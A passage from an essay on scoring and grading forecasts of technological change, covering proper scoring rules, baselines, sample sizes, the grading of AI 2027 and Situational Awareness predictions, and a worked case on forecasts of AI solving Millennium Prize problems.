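No proper score can fully check the extremes, though. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for almost any forecast, there is another with a nearly identical expected score but very different probabilities for the most extreme results. So a good CRPS is weak evidence that someone's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand disaster is right. Lerch and colleagues also found that the ordinary log score was about as good as the weighted scores at telling a correct forecast from an incorrect one, even when the two differed in the extremes.

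Sometimes the shift is defined as the quantity reaching a threshold. For example, S might be "driverless taxis make at least 300 million trips", and X the number of trips if they do. The *outcome-weighted* CRPS removes the part of the forecast below the threshold, rescales the rest, and scores it only if the actual number of trips reaches the threshold. This measures how well the forecaster predicted the size of the shift and ignores the probability they gave to it happening. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) compares this score with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

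The grader can add a Brier score for whether the result passes the threshold, as Allen and colleagues suggest, but it has to apply whether or not the result passes. Their example formula applies it only when the result doesn't pass. This creates the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, since anyone could improve their expected score by saying that the shift almost certainly won't happen.

The split also works for two linked quantities, such as the share of firms using a technology and the resulting gain in productivity. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) proposes a *conditional CRPS*, which scores the forecast of the first quantity and then the forecast of the second given the actual value of the first. A forecaster who overestimated adoption would lose points for that, but not again for the productivity gains they expected from the extra adoption. They must say beforehand what productivity gain they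 would expect at each level of adoption.

### Forecasts that change over time

Forecasters can revise their forecasts while a question is open, so graders often score each day's forecast and average the results. This can go wrong when a question closes early. Suppose a regulator has 100 days to license a driverless taxi firm, and everyone knows that it will do so on day 10 or not at all. A forecaster thinks the chance of a license is 50%.

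If the grader averages over the days the question was open, the forecast on day 1 counts for a tenth of the average if the licence comes, but only a hundredth if it doesn't. The weight depends on the result, so by the rule that Lerch and colleagues give, the best forecast to state on day 1 is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.91

instead of the honest 0.5. The grader can fix this by always dividing by 100 and counting the days after the question closes as zero penalty.

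A time average also mixes forecasts of the shift with forecasts of its consequences. Before confirmation, the forecaster in the earlier taxi example gave the software developers a 0.185 probability of leading the market, and afterwards 0.5. Suppose a rival agreed about everything except the chance of the shift, putting it at 0.75 instead of 0.3. The rival's forecast for the developers would have been 0.39 before confirmation and the same 0.5 afterwards. Suppose also that the developers win, and that the question was open for equally long before and after confirmation.

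| Brier score | Forecaster | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before confirmation | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| After confirmation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Time average | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The two forecasters held identical views on who would win the market, so the whole gap between their average scores comes from their forecasts of the shift. Separate scores for the two periods show this, whereas the averages make it look as if the rival knew more about who would win.

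*A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) reports scores separately for each hand-labelled phase of the epidemic. For a technological shift, the grader should divide the forecasts by a date forecasters knew at the time, such as the day the ministry published its figures. If the label depends on what happened later, as "the start of the boom" does, people who always predict a boom will do well in that period.

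### A baseline that also knows of the shift

A score means little without a baseline, because some questions are easier than others. After the shift is confirmed, the baseline must account for it, or forecasters will get credit just for knowing that the shift happened.

Suppose the taxi forecaster ends at 0.71 after seeing the ministry's figures for the randomly chosen city, and the developers win. The log score is ln(0.71/0.185) = 1.35 higher than it would have been with the old unconditional forecast of 0.185. Anyone who had written down a conditional forecast of 0.5 would have gained 0.99 of that from the confirmation alone. The remaining 0.35 comes from interpreting the city's figures. Hanson's market separates the two gains automatically, because it pays each person only for improving on the forecast they replaced.

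Whether a forecast looks good can depend on the baseline it is compared with. For the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, the old trend was 28 points too low, and the newer trend, as of April 2025, was only 3 points too low. A forecast that was 9 points too low would have had about a third of the old trend's error but three times the newer trend's. Such ratios are common, although Bosse and colleagues note that dividing by a baseline's average score is, strictly speaking, improper. Subtracting the baseline's score avoids this problem because the forecaster can't influence the amount subtracted.

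Baselines also go out of date. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch complains that ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasting systems, compares current AI systems with forecasts superforecasters made two years earlier on entirely different questions. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which has an interest in how well superforecasters compare with AI, but the complaint is reasonable. If the newer questions are easier, the AI systems will seem to have improved more than they have.

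### How many outcomes it takes

Even with the right score and baseline, a better forecaster often loses by chance. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always stated the true probability, and others whose forecasts contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

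A formula gives the number of questions for a simple case. Suppose every event has a true probability p, one forecaster always states p, and the other is always wrong by δ. The average difference between their Brier scores is δ², and the standard deviation of the difference on one question is 2δ√(p(1 − p)). For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the grader needs about

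n = 31p(1 − p)/δ²

independent questions. With p = 0.3, that is about 650 questions to detect an error of 10 percentage points, 160 for 20 points and 40 for 40 points. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, gives a similar figure from experience, on the order of 100 different questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. A hundred independent outcomes is therefore a reasonable minimum for comparing two forecasters who differ substantially, and similar forecasters need several hundred.

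Few people have forecast a hundred technological shifts. It is easier to find a hundred consequences of one shift, but they aren't independent. If driverless taxis spread faster than expected, forecasts of trips, fares, drivers' jobs and parking will probably all miss together. When the score differences on n questions have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

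independent questions. With 50 consequences and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. Adding more consequences of the same shift can never bring it above five, because the limit is 1/r. To get the equivalent of 100 independent questions, the grader would need 50 consequences from each of about 22 separate shifts.

A grader with only one or two shifts can still report how strongly the results favour each forecaster. The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it can be converted into odds. Ana had given the shift a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.3, so when it happened, it was evidence of 2.7 to 1 in Ana's favour. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to have the right probabilities for the shift should now put 73% on Ana. The outcome that followed favoured Ben's forecast of the consequences by 5 to 1, which would move someone from even odds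 to 83% on Ben. Neither percentage is close to proof, and both would be lower for anyone who suspected beforehand that Ana and Ben were both wrong.

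## Grading written scenarios and dated predictions

Proper scoring rules need probabilities, but many forecasts of what follows a technological shift don't include any. Some are stories about how events will unfold, and others are lists of events expected by certain dates. A grader can still check them, but has to decide what counts as correct, how to treat events that happen late, and how to combine the results.

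*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it contains many numbers and people have graded it several times. In its scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human within the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy but presented the scenario as one of many possible futures. A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 15 independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 3.5%. Graders therefore need to measure how close the scenario came to what happened.

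### Turning predictions into a pace

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It converted each of 15 numerical predictions into a *pace*, the ratio of actual progress to predicted progress. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

The table shows three of the predictions, with paces estimated from the published figures. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix bugs in real software.

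| Prediction | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% | about 0.2 |
| Leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |

The first pace compares how much the score rose, which was 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The second compares how long OpenAI's valuation took to rise from $300 billion, when the scenario appeared in April 2025, to $500 billion, which was six months instead of the predicted two or three.

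Overall, the AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI taking over programming at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, which moves that date to about December 2027. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the estimate to mid-2028.

### How the grader's choices change the grade

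Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Across all 15, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. The AI Futures Project considers computing power less central than measures of what AI can do, so it preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58–66%.

Suppose the seven computing predictions have a pace of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, have a pace of 0.5. The average pace is then 0.73 across the predictions but 0.6 across the five categories. The group reported both averages and used the less flattering one as its headline figure, but a grader who sets the weights before seeing any results doesn't have to rely on readers' trust.

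Averaging ratios can also make events seem fast or slow depending on which ratio is used. Suppose one event arrives in half the predicted time and another takes twice the predicted time. Their paces (predicted time divided by actual time) are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so events seem to be running 25% faster than predicted. But the ratios of actual to predicted time are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so events seem to be taking 25% longer than predicted. The geometric mean is 1 either way, but if any pace is zero, the geometric mean of the paces is zero regardless of the others.

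The grade also depends on the starting point. Kokotajlo and colleagues now think they overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they expected the speed-up to grow from 1.2 to 1.4 and it actually grew from 1.0 to 1.2. The pace is 0 if measured from the original starting estimate, because the speed-up only reached 1.2, but 1 if measured from the revised estimate, because the speed-up grew by the full 0.2 they predicted. A grader should therefore report the accuracy of the starting estimate separately from the accuracy of the predicted growth.

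METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the forecasting group had shared, but that graph contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's forecasting model. The 1.04 figure is a fairer test of the model, but 0.66 is the right grade for the graph people saw.

The scenario's dates were also earlier than its writers' median forecasts, although they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's median date for an AI that outperforms human programmers as 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. If progress were steady, that median would imply at most 40% of the scenario's pace. So the 65% result was faster than Lifland had expected, though slower than the scenario.

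The same update graded the scenario again in August 2026. It put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the choice of metrics and average, and used about 75% as the main figure. The rise from 65% reflects changes in the grading as well as faster progress. Lifland and colleagues removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench. Removing them makes sense for estimating the current speed of progress, but an assessment of the forecasters should still include them.

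### What a pace can hide

Suppose a scenario published in January 2028 predicts that by January 2030, driverless taxis will halve taxi fares and cities will turn a fifth of their car parks into housing. Fares halve early, but the car parks never close.

| Outcome | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares halve | 24 months | 16 months | 1.5 |
| A fifth of car parks become housing | 24 months | never | 0 |
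| Average | | | 0.75 |

A reader who sees only the average will think the scenario is right but behind schedule, and will expect both outcomes after 24/0.75 = 32 months, in September 2030. By then fares will have been low for 16 months, but the car parks will still be open. Waiting longer won't change that, because the scenario was wrong about what cities would do with them.

*AI 2027* includes an example of an outcome that may never happen. In its section on mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that this seemed not to have happened. A pace of 0 doesn't show whether the Chinese government is about to act or has decided against it.

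A pace is most useful for a quantity that moves steadily in one direction, such as revenue or computing power, but the grader still has to account for the shape of the growth. *2026 AI and UX Predictions* (Nielsen, 2026) gives each of 18 predictions for the year a percentage for how much of it has come true by midyear, and counts about 50% as on track. That works for a quantity that grows by the same amount each month. But one that quadruples over the year at a constant growth rate has only doubled by midyear, which is a third of the total increase, so it would look late even though it is on schedule. Comparing logarithms solves this, because doubling is halfway to quadrupling on a log scale.

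The early pace of progress is also weak evidence about later acceleration. The most extreme events in *AI 2027* happen after AI starts doing most of the research on AI, so the pace in 2025 mainly tests the part of the scenario before then. In August 2026 the speed-up of software research was well behind the scenario. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a new estimate from METR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to conclude that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of the scenario. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

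November 2026 was 19 months after publication, so being five months ahead implies a pace of about 24/19, or 1.26. METR's estimate is rough, and it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical speed (from all causes, not only AI). But even if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, someone who applied August's 75% to every later date would have missed a large change in the measure that matters most to the scenario.

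### Yearly predictions and running scorecards

A simpler approach is to make predictions for a fixed period and mark each one right or wrong. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of 69 graded predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

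The writers grade themselves, but they publish a reason for every verdict and leave the original wording unchanged so readers can check the grades. They have the most room to be generous when grading partial hits. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. With half credit for partial hits, accuracy fell from 60% the year before to 45%, which looks like a moderately bad year. Counting only full hits, it fell from 50% to 20%.

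One of those partial hits was the State of AI Report's prediction about opposition to data centres in the US. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the report had also predicted that it would affect the 2026 election results. A forecast can also be a partial hit if the predicted event happens on a smaller scale, or if the predicted trend comes through a different company. Giving half a point for each of these errors hides which one the forecaster tends to make.

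As with Kahn and Wiener's list, the hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely outsiders thought each prediction was. The writers argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. The editors could test this by asking a few outsiders for probabilities before publishing each year's list.

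A prediction is a miss if the event hasn't happened after a year, even if it happens later. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. This was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model was also a miss at first and came true later.

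The writers accept these misses, and they are right to, since almost any prediction of growth comes true eventually. But someone planning for the next decade would want to know that the chip prediction came true three years late. A grader can record the miss and grade the prediction again at a later date fixed in advance, such as after three times the original period. The chip prediction would then fail at one year and probably again at three, while a prediction that was six months late would pass the second check.

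*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains predictions with many different deadlines. In *How did Leo do?*, Harris (2026) picked AI revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous figure in March was $60 billion. A reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with months to go. The gap was also small in time, since revenue would grow from $60 billion to $100 billion in five to six months if it tripled each year.

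Another reader turned the evaluation into a running scorecard for the essay's second anniversary. The tally, posted under *How did Leo do?*, listed three claims as on track, about AI's abilities, the growth of computing and algorithms, and investment. It listed one claim as wrong and two as open. The open claims were that human-level AI would arrive by 2027 and that the US government would start its own project to build it.

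"Open" is a fairer verdict than "miss" for a claim that isn't due yet. "On track" is more doubtful because it gives credit early, and most easily to claims that continue an existing trend. The boldest claims stay open longest, so a score of three out of four is weak evidence about them. As with the State of AI Report, there is no record of how likely other people in 2024 thought these claims were.

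The scorecard graded only one claim as wrong, the claim that openly available models would fade, because it put the best of them only three to six months behind the leading closed models. A defender could reply that Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay closed, which was true. The same person extracts, interprets and grades the claims, so the verdict depends on how that person reads them.

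### A procedure for grading

The grader should fix the criteria before the results are in, even if the forecaster didn't. Anthropic had left its prediction rather vague, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out in advance what would prove it true or false. Redwood's writer thought the prediction unlikely to come true, so the criteria were more likely to be too hard than too easy. Ideally, the forecaster also agrees to the criteria in advance.

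Fixed criteria also prevent arguments about whether to replace a measure that gives a disappointing result. In August, Lifland and colleagues found the largest error in public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey they used. They wondered whether another measure would have been better, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may well be right, but nobody should switch measures after seeing the result.

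Outside graders help, but they aren't always stricter than the forecasters. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. But the scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, and the best model had reached only 81% by the end of the year. Graders also have to agree on what counts as a prediction. The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions for 2025, while the *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose maker wants to create a sense of urgency about AI safety, follows 53 from the whole scenario.

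The graders should then separately judge each prediction's direction, size, date and mechanism (how the outcome was supposed to come about). Three forecasts show how different the errors can be.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of US homes with two-way videotex by 2000 | Right | About right, if the internet counts | About right | Wrong: personal computers, not terminals |
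| 150 GW of US nuclear power in 1980 | Right | Almost three times too high | Not reached even by 2000 | Wrong: costs rose |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Right | A fifth of the predicted rise | Late | Not stated |

Checking the mechanism can expose an error that the other verdicts miss. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated when AI would become transformative. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would get, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% to a 243-fold one. Checking only the spending would have led a grader to call the forecast a success, while the final date alone would not have shown that most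 of it was sound.

The last step is to compare the forecast with a naive one, such as no change or a continuation of the recent trend. For SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, a forecast of no change from 72% would have been off by 2.5 points. *AI 2027* correctly predicted an increase but was off by 10.5 points.

Comparing a scenario with other people's forecasts from the same time is a harder test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025. They were too high by 7 points, so optimism about that benchmark was common. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while *AI 2027*'s forecast of OpenAI's revenue was only about 10% too low. The two revenue questions differ, but the comparison suggests that the scenario predicted revenue better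 than most informed people did at the time.

The forecasters at FutureSearch (2026) offer weaker evidence of the same kind. They studied the models behind *AI 2027* before its publication and expected slower progress. A year later, one of them recalled that the scenario had seemed far-fetched but said that many of its specific predictions now looked close to reality. This suggests that some of those predictions were surprising when Kokotajlo and colleagues made them, though probabilities recorded in 2025 would be much better evidence than a memory of doubt.

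## A worked case: AI in mathematics, 2025–2026

Mathematics is a convenient field for trying out the whole procedure because a computer can check a proof and the most famous open problems have been on a public list since 2000. The confirmed shift came in July 2025, when AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. This showed what AI could do with contest problems in a few hours, but not how it would do on research problems, which can take years and may have no solution that anyone can find.

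### How well forecasters saw the shift coming

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on the risks it covered. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the IMO by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

| Forecast of IMO gold | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |
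| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| Always answering 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both did very badly. Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups also underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so their underestimates about AI didn't simply reflect caution about all technology.

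By early 2025, people who followed AI closely were forecasting much more accurately. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the best end-of-year score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check, was 40%. The actual best score was 40.7%, up from 2% when the survey opened and 24% soon afterwards. Gold at the IMO surprised these forecasters much less than it would have in 2022.

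### What they expected next

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes of $1 million each in 2000. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September, a few weeks after the olympiad, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The experts' median estimates, in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

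The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, close to the experts' 20.4%. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' forecasts about the olympiad had differed by almost a factor of four. The participants were not all the same, so the smaller gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The experts disagreed more among themselves. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

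People with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. These forecasters also cited the olympiad, FrontierMath, and the fact that proofs are easy to verify.

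Those with low forecasts replied that gifted students can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques. AI still solved fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Many thought that a Millennium problem would need new concepts and that AI couldn't supply them. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Others based their forecasts on the record of one Millennium problem solved in 25 years, or on the prize rules.

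Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says the DeepMind statement influenced him most. He also ran a "pre-mortem", in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why, and decided he was more likely underestimating progress than overestimating it.

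The forecasting site Metaculus had a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The AI has to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof.

| Date of forecast | Chance before 2030 | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 39.3% | December 2033 | 14 |
| August 2025 | 26.8% | August 2035 | 18 |
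| June 2026 | 26.5% | December 2035 | 17 |

The probability fell between January and August, even though AI won its gold in between, and then barely moved on Metaculus over the next ten months. So few people were forecasting that one or two newcomers could have caused the fall. In November 2025, a larger group of 230 people gave a 38% chance on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). On a related question about individual problems, the median dates from 21 forecasters were 2052 for Yang–Mills, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and 2072 for P versus NP.

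### What happened

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, even if the fluid starts out moving smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that they can. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work. Writing and checking it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, took another 17 hours.

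The proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) objects that this isn't the Millennium problem and that mathematicians expect the forced version to be much easier. The second point is fair, but the official description includes the forced version among the statements that would settle the problem, and OpenAI proved two of those statements. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result that uses no outside force.

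OpenAI's next result, in October, was half of the Yang–Mills problem. The full problem requires a rigorous construction of a quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above empty space. OpenAI's AI did the first part, proving that the theory exists. A committee of physicists examined the proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish the claim. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

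The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released a proof on the same day as the stronger Navier–Stokes result (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the proof and the statement it proves. They used two independent tools to compare that statement with Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

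### Checking the questions against their wording

The panel's question can't be marked "yes" yet because, as Mayland explains, "solved" means that the Clay Institute has said so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 can't meet those conditions before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve "no" unless the institute changes its rules. The 2030 question is still open.

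The wait could be much longer than two years. The Poincaré conjecture took more than seven years from the first paper to the award. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its evaluation would be "deliberately unhurried". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute praised the Riemann proof as historic but said it expected an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding". It looks for acceptance that comes from such understanding, which could take years for a proof of 17 million lines.

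The Yang–Mills result can't count as a solution on its own, because only a complete solution is eligible under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules*, and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the mass gap as open.

The proofs probably also meet the remaining condition in the panel's question. If AI only assisted, five specialists would have to agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

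Metaculus' condition that the AI operate "independently" is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups of agents, moved agents from other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes autonomous agents working under mathematicians' direction, while the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Both descriptions are accurate, and whoever resolves the question could reasonably decide either way. The Riemann proof is a weaker candidate because Alpöge wrote that he had found it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

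### Scoring the forecasts

Only the olympiad forecasts above have formally resolved. A grader can still calculate how the others will score under the official wording, where it is clear, and how they would score if a correct proof were enough.

| Forecast | Probability | Official wording (Brier, log) | A correct proof is enough (Brier, log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.01, −0.11 | 0.81, −2.30 |
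| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.0004, −0.02 | 0.96, −3.91 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20.4% | open | 0.63, −1.59 |
| Median superforecaster, by 2030 | 20.5% | open | 0.63, −1.58 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | open | 0.36, −0.92 |
| Metaculus in August 2025, before 2030 | 26.8% | open | 0.54, −1.32 |

Mayland's forecast for 2027 is nearly perfect under the official wording and the worst in the table under the other. The official score is the right one for him because he explicitly based his 2% on the two-year rule. But it measures how carefully he read the question, not how well he understood AI.

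The median expert seems not to have applied the two-year rule. Anyone who applied it and still gave 10% for 2027 must have believed there was at least a 10% chance of a published solution by the end of 2025, about four months away. It's more likely that many experts didn't know the rule or ignored it, and forecast when a solution would be found. The last column is closer to a fair test of their forecasts.

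By the same reasoning, Mayland was more optimistic than he appears. A "yes" by the end of 2030 requires a published solution by the end of 2028, so he must have thought such a solution at least 40% likely.

### What a sound revision would have looked like

A forecaster in August 2025 could have started with the record of the Millennium Prize problems. Six had stayed open for 25 years and the seventh had lasted about three, which makes one solution in roughly 155 problem-years. At that rate, the chance that somebody would solve at least one of the remaining six by the end of 2030 was about 19%, even if AI contributed nothing new.

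Mayland preferred to count from when the problems were first posed, on average about a century ago. One solution in 700 problem-years gives an estimate of less than 5%. But the Clay Institute put only unsolved problems on its list, so the years before 2000 could not contain a success, and including them biases the estimate downward. Counting from 2000 avoids that bias, though a rate based on a single solution is very uncertain.

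The record of human mathematicians is also no guide to what better AI would add. The olympiad helped with that mainly as evidence of how fast AI was improving. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had given a 20% chance that AI's mathematical ability would improve fast, and had put the chance of gold by 2025 at 35% if it did and 2% if it didn't. (These numbers are invented, but they give the 8.6% chance of gold that the experts actually forecast.) After the gold medal, the probability of fast progress rises to 81%. If AI has a 40% chance of producing a solution by the end of 2030 under fast progress, and a 5% chance under slow progress, the forecast for a solution rises from 12% to 33%.

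With the same likelihoods, someone who started from the superforecasters' 2.3% would have given fast progress a prior probability of only 0.009, and the final forecast would be 0.10. By 2025 that would have been too low, because the medal was one of several surprises, including faster than expected improvement on the benchmarks.

FrontierMath scores were more direct evidence about research. Low scores on the hardest problems were a good reason for doubt in the short run, but not as far ahead as 2030, because the overall score had risen from 2% to 24% within weeks at the end of 2024. Forecasters lacked a test on real, unpublished research problems. Mathematicians later organised one, and Harvard FAS describes its June 2026 round, in which human referees judged AI's answers to problems that were far easier than a Millennium problem, with known solutions that ran to eight pages.

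Hassabis's statement is still hard to weigh. His deadline was July 2026 and the Navier–Stokes solution came in September, so he had the right problem and nearly the right date, but another company produced the proof. A forecaster in 2025 would have had to ask how often heads of AI companies make such statements when no solution is close, and was right not to treat this one as decisive.

The argument that AI couldn't invent new concepts has fared worse. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October and classified some of their central ideas as new devices and others as combinations of known ones. One new device, from a proof about how many electrons an atom can hold, conditions the electrons' state on blurred observations of their positions. The study can't prove that AI had this ability in 2025, but the argument was about whether the current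 kind of AI could *ever* do such work, and forecasters should have given that argument less weight in their forecasts for 2030 and 2040.

This evidence would have supported a probability of about 20–40% for an AI-produced or AI-assisted solution by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecast was at the bottom of that range, which was too low but defensible. If a correct proof is enough to count as a solution, raising the forecast from 20.4% to 33% would have improved the log score from −1.59 to −1.11. By this estimate, less than a third of the median expert's penalty was avoidable without hindsight.

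The early date was the bigger surprise. If a forecaster gives 33% to the period up to the end of 2030 and spreads the risk evenly, the chance of a solution in the first year is about 7%. Nobody in August 2025 could have known that OpenAI would start training a much stronger model on 28 August 2026, or that rumours about a rival's work would lead it to try every open Millennium problem four days later. Even in August 2026, three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* described the Riemann hypothesis as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians wouldn't try to make progress on it.

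### Why these results are little more than one test

The three results came within eleven weeks but had common causes, so they are weaker evidence against forecasters who gave low probabilities than three independent results would be. The same company produced the first two. Its agents solved Navier–Stokes after the staff saw them succeed on a related problem, the Euler equations, and moved agents across. The staff had begun because they heard rumours that two Millennium problems had already been solved, and they later traced those rumours to Alpöge and Buckmaster. All three results also depended on the same generation of AI.

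If the results have a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible figure, three of them carry about as much information as 1.15 independent results. The panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 aren't separate tests either, since the same proof could settle both.

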